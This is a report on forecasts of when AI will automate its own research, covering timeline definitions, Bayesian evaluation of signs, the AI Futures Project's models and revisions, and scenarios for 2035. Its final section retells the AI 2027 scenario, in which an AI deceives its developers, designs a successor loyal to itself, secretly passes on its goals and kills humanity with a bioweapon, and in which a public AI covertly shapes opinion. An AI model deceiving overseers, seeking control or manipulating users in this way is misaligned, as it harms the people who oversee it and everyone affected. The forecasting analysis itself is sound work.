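# Signs that AI is on a short timeline, and what the world of 2035 would look like in each case

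## What a short timeline means and what counts as a sign of one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, such as the ability to do most of the work that people do now. Such forecasts used to cluster around the middle of the century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes how surveys of researchers, prediction markets and models based on computing trends all moved towards nearer dates over about five years. In the autumn of 2026 some forecasters moved their dates nearer still. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), quoted several who expect or fear runaway AI progress within about a year, and added that many premises of their arguments remain in dispute.

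To judge in December 2026 whether AI is on a short timeline, we first need to define one. In this report, a timeline is short if AI that can do AI research without people arrives by about the end of 2030, long if it does not arrive before about 2040, and intermediate if it arrives in between. The cut-off years are only a convention.

The choice of milestone matters more. Automation of AI research means using AI to do the work that improves AI, and it ranges from help with coding to running the whole process. AI that could run the whole process could build better AI, which would then improve AI faster still. Forecasters call this rapidly accelerating loop an intelligence explosion. The acceleration might not last. In simulations for *AI Futures Model* (2025), by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, some runs went from full automation of AI research to vastly superhuman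 AI within months, while others stalled until more computing power became available. Still, a government needs different plans if the loop could start in 2028 than if it couldn't start until 2045.

Current forecasts fall on all sides of these lines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave even odds of human-level AI by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The median expert surveyed by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave 2050, on the condition that it comes this century (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). These dates span 23 years, partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because the three forecasts are about different events.

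### Capability, use and social change

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates that forecasters often treat as one. A capability exists once a system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Operational deployment comes when people have built the capability into widely used products or routines. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or the balance of power between states are large enough to measure. So a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

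The length of time between the dates is disputed. American manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues cite both cases and add that sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own diffusion (its spread from first demonstration into ordinary use).

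A company can also use a model in its own work, which is called internal deployment. It could hand its research to an AI for months while the public used older models and the economic statistics showed nothing unusual. A short timeline, as defined above, depends only on the first of the three dates, so an ordinary-looking economy in early 2031 would be compatible with one.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes six dates that people mean when they talk about timelines. They include the date when people are no longer involved in AI research, the date of some first impact on the physical world, and a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz expects control to slip away gradually, so the point of no return might pass without anyone noticing.

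### How a definition moves a forecast by decades

Even when people keep these dates apart, small changes in a question's wording can produce very different answers. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. For both questions, they told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecasts gave even odds for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116.

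That is a gap of 69 years between two events that should be nearly the same, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it. The wording alone may be responsible. But respondents to the occupation question had first considered four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), which may have made automation seem harder, and only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have been thinking of adoption despite being told not to. Even within the question about tasks, the format strongly affected the answers. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

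So a date means little without the exact question behind it, especially for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, requires AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. LEAP's definition requires a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could meet the usual definition without meeting either of the other two.

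### Two milestones and a measure

A narrower term is "superhuman AI researcher". Lifland and colleagues say one arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is the closest thing to a precise definition of "AI that can do AI research without people". The AI Futures Project defines it by coding and "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The AI must be able to replace all of a project's human coders while using 5% of the company's compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems. With another 1%, it must match the research taste of a staff whose members are all as good as the project's best current researcher.

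Top-expert-dominating AI is broader, since it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all work done on a computer. In the AI Futures Project's version, a system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the present-day United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do all of those jobs at once. The definition is about what the system could do, so it doesn't require anybody to lose a job.

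An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* as a way to express AI ability in human terms. It does not by itself show who needs whom. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and times the successful attempts, then runs the AI on the same tasks, several times each. It fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time a person needs, and finds where that chance is 50%. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the fitted chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t*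 equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person ten hours, not to how long an AI can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The person in the comparison is like a new hire or an outside contractor, who lacks the background of an experienced employee. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and picks ones with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Much real work has unclear instructions, requires a lot of context, involves other people, or is hard to measure for success.

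### What makes an observation informative

An observation is a sign of a short timeline only if it is more likely on a short timeline than otherwise. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, calls this property diagnosticity. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, his method is to list the hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then find the evidence that helps most in choosing between hypotheses. Newman does something similar for AI by writing a slow scenario and a fast one and looking for where they differ.

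Rising scores on difficult tests of mathematics and research engineering do little to distinguish the two scenarios, because they are expected in both. In Newman's slow scenario, AI systems keep improving on these tests, but the gains stay within neat problems that have clear answers. Success at drafting a marketing campaign from material scattered around a company would distinguish the scenarios better. Slow uptake of AI by businesses is likewise weak evidence for a long timeline, because inertia and regulation could hold back its use without holding back its development.

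Suppose somebody thinks a short timeline has a 30% chance, then sees a sign that has an 80% chance of appearing on a short timeline and a 40% chance otherwise. Out of 100 possible worlds, 30 have a short timeline, and the sign appears in 24 of them. It also appears in 28 of the other 70. Of the 52 worlds with the sign, 24 have a short timeline, so seeing the sign raises the chance from 30% to about 46%. The general rule, Bayes' rule, is to multiply the starting odds (3 to 7) by the ratio of the two chances (here 2), which gives 6 to 7.

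| Chance of the sign on a short timeline | Chance otherwise | Probability of a short timeline if the sign appears | If it does not appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 46% | 13% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |

A sign that is equally likely whether the timeline is short or long is not evidence for either, however dramatic it is. A sign that is unlikely even on a short timeline can still be very strong evidence for one, because it would be much rarer otherwise, and its absence is only weak evidence against one. If a sign that should be common on a short timeline doesn't appear, that is evidence against a short timeline, provided someone was in a position to see it.

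"Otherwise" covers both intermediate and long timelines, which can mislead. If a sign is equally common on short and intermediate timelines but rare on long ones, seeing it should make a long timeline less likely and leave the relative odds of the other two unchanged. Such a sign isn't enough to conclude that AI will automate its own research by 2030, because it fits 2036 just as well.

The 80% and the 40% are judgements, not figures anyone can look up, and much of the argument over timelines is about them. Two people can accept the same measurement and disagree about how surprising it would be in a slow world. It helps to write the numbers down before the observation comes in, when there is less temptation to adjust them.

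Signs can also overlap. Two independent signs, each twice as likely on a short timeline, would raise the starting 30% to about 63%, but if the second follows automatically from the first, the probability stays at 46%. For example, on 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate that AI development at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was going roughly twice as fast as before. Five days later Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward, and named METR's report as the biggest single source of the change. Mowshowitz lists other prominent people who revised their timelines in response to the same report. Treating the report and each of these revisions as separate signs would count one investigation several times. A forecaster who checks the evidence and finds it convincing does add something, but much less than one who finds different evidence.

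### Three qualities of a useful sign

The first question to ask about a sign is how well it separates the cases, which the ratio in the worked example measures. The other two questions are who can see the sign and how much notice it gives.

Visibility matters because some of the best evidence is inside companies. Newman thinks the most important question is probably how much AI speeds up AI research, and doubts that anyone outside the leading laboratories will be able to see the answer. Sarma and colleagues also think the companies are best placed to track this speedup. For the METR report, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones reported that the company redacted the most important evidence from the published version on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders had to decide how far to trust the report's conclusion without seeing that evidence. When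 only insiders can see a sign, a lack of public reports about it does not justify the drop to 13% in the table.

Notice is the time between a sign and the change it indicates. A leading sign appears before the change, and a lagging sign appears during or after it. How much notice is enough depends on the response. A law that takes two years to pass and enforce needs a sign at least two years ahead. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should follow what AI can do, since a dangerous capability can matter before it is in wide use, while labour and education policy can wait for effects in the economy. The signs anyone can check often come late. For example, if a company first automates AI research internally, public productivity statistics could look normal until well afterwards.

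## The case that AI will automate its own research within a few years

Most people who expect a short timeline argue that AI research is largely writing software and running experiments on it. They say AI is already good at writing software and is getting better at experiments, and that each part of the work it takes over speeds up progress on the rest. They disagree about how fast that would go and whether a shortage of computing power would stall it.

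### Coding, then experiments, then the choice of what to try

Clark's May 2026 essay, *Automating AI Research*, makes the case from public test results. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and so knows the work well but also has a stake in it. The essay starts with coding because AI systems are made of code. On SWE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can fix real problems from software projects, the best score rose from about 2% at the test's release in late 2023 to 93.9% by the time Clark wrote.

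Researchers also have to run experiments, and AI scores on tests of this work have risen too. In CORE-Bench, an AI gets the code behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up the training code of a small language model. A person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 achieved a 2.9-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. AI did worse on PostTrainBench, where it has to train small open models further. The best AI systems scored 25% to 28% in April, against 51% for the versions that human researchers had made.

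That leaves research taste, the skill of deciding what to try. In May, Clark thought AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but doubted that it needed to. A few inventions have transformed the field, such as the transformer, the design behind most current language models. But researchers mostly take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. If AI research is mainly this "unglamorous" engineering, an uncreative AI could still improve itself, though more slowly. As a reason for doubt, Clark notes that the Go program AlphaGo played a famously original move in 2016, and ten years later no more impressive flash of insight had replaced it as the standard example. Clark wrote that before the autumn's surge of AI results in mathematics, which has changed some people's minds.

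The three parts of the job affect one another. AI that writes all the code lets a company set up experiments faster. More experiments lead to better AI, including AI with better taste. With better taste, the company learns more from each experiment, which matters because computing power for experiments stays scarce even when code is easy to produce. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that coding help will matter less as the process continues, and that an intelligence explosion would come mainly from better taste.

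Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how fast AI's research taste improves and how fast good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose AI takes 12 months to double the pace of software research. If each further doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, the next two take 8.4 and 5.9 months, and an endless series of doublings would fit into 40 months, though some limit would intervene in practice. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, the next two take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and there is no runaway acceleration. The AI Futures Project assumed roughly the 70% figure in early 2025. By December 2025 its median estimate, counting improvements in taste alone, was the slower case, although doublings still got faster in 38% of its simulations. Growth in the supply of chips would add some speed.

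The number of AI workers also matters. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, written in early 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball expects the effective workforce of each leading AI company to grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of them AI agents. He says this depends on three assumptions: that AI research consists of things like optimising software and designing training experiments, much of which is software engineering; that AI models are reaching high levels of human competence; and that the companies are telling the truth about their plans and about how much of their code AI already writes. The first two seem to me the most disputed, since a company with 100,000 agents and no spare chips could write a great deal of code that it couldn't test.

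### How the AI Futures Model turns evidence into dates

The AI Futures Model estimates dates for this sequence. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next two are the superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI. The last is superintelligence, defined as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

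The model tracks *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted upwards as better software gets more out of the same chips. The forecasters project its growth from trends in chips and staff and from AI's own contribution. Nobody can measure in advance how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, so they choose something they can measure, guess what its value would be when the Automated Coder arrives, and extend the trend to that point. They call this an anchor.

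The forecast's original anchor was METR's time horizon, but nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, asked in December 2025 whether an AI would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person a month, or at tasks that take 100 years. If horizons double every four months, AI would reach those two thresholds almost three and a half years apart. Whether the doublings speed up matters even more. The group prefers a curve in which each doubling comes faster than the last, because it thinks AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length. When Kokotajlo assumed steady doublings instead and changed nothing else, his forecast put the Automated Coder five years later, in 2034.

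In August 2026 the group added two more anchors. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, favour coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simplest version of their method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every *d* months. If uplift is *u* today, it reaches a target *U* after *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. Uplift would then reach the target after a little over four doublings, or 21 months, in May 2028. The other rows in this table apply the same formula with one input changed.

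| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | Early 2030 |
| Target uplift is 32 | September 2028 |

The target is the most arbitrary of the three guesses, but it moves the date by only a few months, which is an advantage over time horizon. The doubling time matters most, and the evidence for it is thin. In surveys, Anthropic's staff put their own coding uplift at 1.25 and seven months later at 4, which implies a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was ahead of the company's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 in deference to colleagues. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant exaggeration would have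 a limited effect on the estimated growth rate, but one that grew with their enthusiasm for the product would distort it badly. The evidence for today's uplift is also mixed. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

The third anchor is the revenue of the leading AI company. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. The forecasters extend that relationship to guess a company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder. This is the least direct method, because revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

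All three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is modest evidence, because all the guesses came from one person with one general picture of AI progress. The forecasters say they may have unconsciously leaned towards inputs that confirmed their views.

### How the group's forecasts have moved

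*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians (the dates with even odds on either side) were later because the forecasts had a long tail of later dates. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028 when the story was published, and other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Many readers still took 2027 as the group's central forecast.

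| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

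The forecasts moved to later dates in December 2025 with the new model. With Lifland's inputs, it put full automation of coding as much as five years later than the previous model had. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much partly automated research would speed up progress, due in part to fixing a bug. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about one year, and including the computing power that experiments need added about another. Revised estimates of other inputs, mainly time horizon, added the last. So most of the change came from rethinking how AI research works, and comparatively little from events in 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years from 2027, but it compared the old most likely year with a new median, which overstated how far the forecasters had moved.

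In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that AI coding had advanced faster than the forecasters expected. METR had revised its set of tasks, and the newest models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. The forecasters cut their estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. This change was a judgement about what the measurements mean, and like the shorter doubling time, it brought his forecast forward. Sales also suggested fast progress, with Anthropic's coding product earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

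The August update introduced the two new anchors and made a smaller shift in the forecasts. It also included each forecaster's uncertainty. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070. Brendan Halstead, forecasting for the first time, had a median of January 2029. By then the group estimated that AI was advancing at roughly three quarters of the pace in *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo used this estimate as a further check.

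METR's report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic came out less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because limited computing power would hold back a more productive workforce.

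They then tried several ways of extending the new figures. A straight-line projection of AI's research taste gave July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Extending Anthropic's own chart of the share of its research work done by AI gave late 2027, and extending staff estimates of the speed-up to their work gave mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 times in November. Half of these produced a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May as well gave later dates.

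These results agree fairly well, but nearly all use data from one company. The filtered runs need particular caution. If a model assigned less than a 4% chance to what happened, either something unlikely occurred or the model is wrong. If the model is wrong, the few runs that matched may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they invited corrections.

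All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group was vague about this condition until August, when it decided to forecast only what would happen if AI were developed as fast as technically feasible. It now urges companies to pause, hoping to prevent the future it forecasts. If governments or companies did slow AI down in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher arrived by the end of the year, that would not show that the forecast had been wrong.

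### How other holders differ

Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the November forecast but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. When AI progress speeds up further progress, a small error in the estimated acceleration becomes a large error in the predicted date. Mowshowitz thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

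Clark puts the chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by the end of 2027. Clark does not expect it by the end of 2027 because of the doubts about creativity, but thinks a demonstration with smaller, cheaper models could come sooner.

These forecasts are hard to compare because they define automation differently. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Cotra counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace. A much earlier milestone, which Cotra calls adequacy, is when AI could make any progress without people. Clark's milestone seems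 closer to adequacy, since a model could train a successor without matching a good human team. If so, Clark gives 30% to an easier event than the one Lifland and colleagues think likely in the same year, and they disagree by more than the difference between their figures.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing a government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He didn't derive this estimate from a model. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says there is no quantitative model or suitable set of past cases for the risk of an AI takeover, so any number is a subjective opinion.

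Christiano argues by analogy with mathematics. In October 2026 AI produced a surge of results that, in Christiano's view, surpassed the previous decade's. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes the question this raised: "what if the same thing happened in machine learning"? Christiano concedes that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts more money and attention, because automating it is a main goal of the AI companies. A computer can check a proof in minutes, while testing an idea about training a large model may take weeks on expensive chips. The surge in mathematics is therefore better evidence that AI can have good research ideas than that it can test them quickly.

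The same surge was a major reason the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In an essay of 13 November, quoted in Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away and "possibly only a couple of months". He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. This is slower than the AI Futures Project's forecast, but still clearly a short timeline.

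### More than one route

Nearly all the forecasts so far depend on AI improving AI. Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* examines whether the early arrival of transformative AI depends on this, and describes seven ways to reach it by 2035. The paper defines transformative AI as AI that could change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

In the simplest scenario, developers reach transformative AI by continuing to train AI with more computing power, without help from automated research. In another, growth in computing power hits a limit such as cost, but improved AI earns money and attracts investment that removes the limit. In two more, growth in computing power hits the same limit and AI takes over AI research. In one of these, automated research only maintains the present pace of progress, which is enough because transformative AI was already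 close. In the other, it speeds up progress enough to reach transformative AI even though it was still far off. A fifth scenario combines growing computing power with automated research. In the remaining two, someone finds a new approach that produces transformative AI without relying much on more computing power or automated research.

Convergence Analysis argues that the number of plausible routes to transformative AI should raise our confidence that it will arrive early. Splitting one route into seven more detailed versions doesn't change the total probability, so extra routes help only if they could still work when others fail. Some could. Automated research, for example, could still deliver transformative AI if larger training runs stopped producing much better models. But a severe chip shortage would hinder most routes at once, including automated research, which needs chips to run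 both the AI researchers and their experiments.

The list also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Lifland and colleagues draw. AI takes over AI research in only three of the first five scenarios, and the deadline is 2035. So having several routes makes it harder to dismiss transformative AI within a decade, but it adds less to the case that AI will do its own research by 2030.

### What would make them lengthen their timelines

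In December 2025, Kokotajlo listed results that would change the forecast. If AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, that would favour a shorter timeline. If it only doubled or grew less, that would favour a longer one. Slower growth in time horizons and other test scores would also point to later dates. Kokotajlo thought such a slowdown more likely than not within a year or two, because companies had been rapidly expanding one form of training and could not keep doing so at the same rate. By April the trend in time horizons had not slowed, so Kokotajlo shortened the forecast. Kokotajlo also feared that METR might have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to try out on people. A slowdown could then go unnoticed.

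Other members of the group watch for obstacles outside the model. In December 2025, Lifland set a median later than the model's, citing a shortage of good training data and the likelihood that the model contains mistakes. Halstead suggested that a lack of trust could become the limit. If companies couldn't rely on AI to report its results accurately and pursue the goals they set, they would have to keep checking its work, and the speed-up from AI would stop growing even as its technical skill improved.

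Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has long been more cautious than Kokotajlo. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He lists several things that could push the date back. Improvement might become much harder near the top of the human range, where AI has fewer examples to learn from. AI might need a way to keep learning on the job that written notes can't replace. Software progress may also depend more on growing computing power than people thought, which would become apparent if computing power runs short around 2028, as he expects.

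If no leading model can train its own successor by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent a way past it.

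## What 2035 would look like if that case is right

If AI takes over AI research by the end of 2030, it will have at least four years to change everything else before 2035. The people who expect this disagree more about who would control AI than about what it could build in that time. In some accounts people lose control of AI, and in others a very small group keeps it. Governments might also agree to hold back the most powerful systems, or the benefits might spread widely without such an agreement. The AI Futures Project wrote most of the detailed accounts, so their agreement about the technology is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be.

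### People lose control of AI

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings, which split in the autumn of 2027. By then OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at AI research than any person. Researchers there find signs that the AI is deceiving them and pursuing its own goals. The evidence isn't conclusive, and a Chinese rival is only a few months behind. An oversight committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the AI.

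In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep the AI, which then designs a successor that is loyal to it instead of to people. By mid-2028 the successor far surpasses human experts in every field and has nearly complete control of the company's computers. Officials find its advice so good that they keep handing it decisions, so it doesn't have to seize control. America and China waive most regulations in new special economic zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. People lose their jobs, but governments collect enough tax to support them generously, and most people are content. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty. It puts both countries' chips under a joint AI, which secretly inherits the goals of the two AIs that designed it.

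By early 2030 robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and people are in the way of further growth. In mid-2030 the AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons that cause no symptoms until it triggers them with a chemical spray. This branch therefore has no human economy in 2035. Robots have launched trillions of tons of material into space and built rings of satellites around the sun, while data centres and laboratories have reshaped the Earth's surface. All that remains of humanity is a store of genomes and brain scans, and some engineered creatures that resemble people.

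Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that a pathogen could by then spread worldwide unnoticed. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that widespread real-time sequencing of viruses would catch it early, even if the attacker combined several agents that were harmless separately. The scenario lists nanobots as an emerging technology by 2030, and Buterin thinks a world that develops technology that fast could also deploy its defences quickly. His objection is good if several AIs of similar strength exist and some help the defenders. It is weaker in the scenario, where the AI that plans the attack also advises the governments that would have to build the defences.

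### A few people keep control

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops using the suspect AI. OpenBrain goes back to a design whose written reasoning people can read, outside researchers join the company, and the government gives it computing power from its American rivals. The new AIs have the goals their makers intended. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, about four months later than in the race ending.

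By 2029 robots are commonplace, fusion power works and many diseases have cures. Basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries. Some people have makeshift government jobs and others live on the basic income. Within a few more years, AIs and robots will do almost all the work, and almost all government revenue will come from taxing or nationalising AI companies. Anyone who owned the right AI investments is extremely rich, but even the trillionaires rank below the few people who direct the AIs. Around 2030, AIs help to organise a bloodless coup in China, followed by elections. Countries then join a world government called the United Nations, which the United States controls.

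The story stops there. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say the world will probably change much more dramatically by about 2035, and that most people will end up much better off than they expected in 2025.

They are less sure who will be in charge. In 2028 the committee, which includes the President and several allies, controls the world's most powerful AI but lets a mostly fair election go ahead. They argue in an appendix that this arrangement can't last, because people will eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back. The committee must then either give up control or use its AI to end democracy.

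Disagreement within the committee would help democracy. A member who objected to a seizure of power could alert Congress, and if the committee were split, the AIs would not all work for one side. But some members might be ambitious, or afraid that superintelligent investigators would uncover their past crimes if they lost their position. The AI could also offer them a plan that was very unlikely to fail, perhaps one that looked democratic. If they followed it, they could probably keep power indefinitely.

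Kokotajlo and colleagues consider both outcomes plausible and think the committee's members would probably know by 2030 which one they were in, even if nobody else did. An American in 2035 could therefore be rich, safe and free to vote without knowing whether the vote had any effect. Asking an AI might not help, because in the story the public version has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI.

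Power could also become concentrated without superintelligence. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a scenario in which AI agents are very capable but still need human oversight. After a series of crises over faked videos, the United States moves to restrict models that anyone can download, and a few companies come to dominate the market. In one ending, by 2029 even governments can't challenge them.

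### Governments agree to wait

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes Plan A, a policy that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends the policy and predicts what would happen if governments adopted it, but doesn't predict that they will. *AI 2040* contains the group's fullest picture of the mid-2030s.

In the story, America and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before AI would have taken over AI research. They trace the world's AI chips, move them to data centres that both sides can inspect, and jointly control new supplies. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that secretly trained AI on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Companies keep developing AI under a limit that the two governments raise together.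 In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, the governments stop raising the limit and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Even in what Kokotajlo calls a slowdown, the economy grows faster than any in history. Growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours. Countries then agree not to grow by more than 100% a year, and enforce the limit by trading permits for computing power. Without a limit, small differences in growth would upset the balance of power. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's in ten years, since (2.5/2)^10 ≈ 9.3. The countries also confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones, where they can monitor one another for weapons and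 keep the giant factories away from people's homes.

In 2035, AI does about 85% of the work and output doubles in a year, according to the Japanese trade outlet ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. The American government taxes the use of AI and robots and pays every citizen a dividend. Astral Codex Ten says the dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and rises to $1.6 million in 2035, because its value depends on how much computing power the world produces. ITmedia puts the 2035 figure at around $1 million. Either sum would buy an enormous quantity of whatever robots can make, but not everyone could have a Manhattan penthouse, one of the few things that stay scarce in *AI 2027*.

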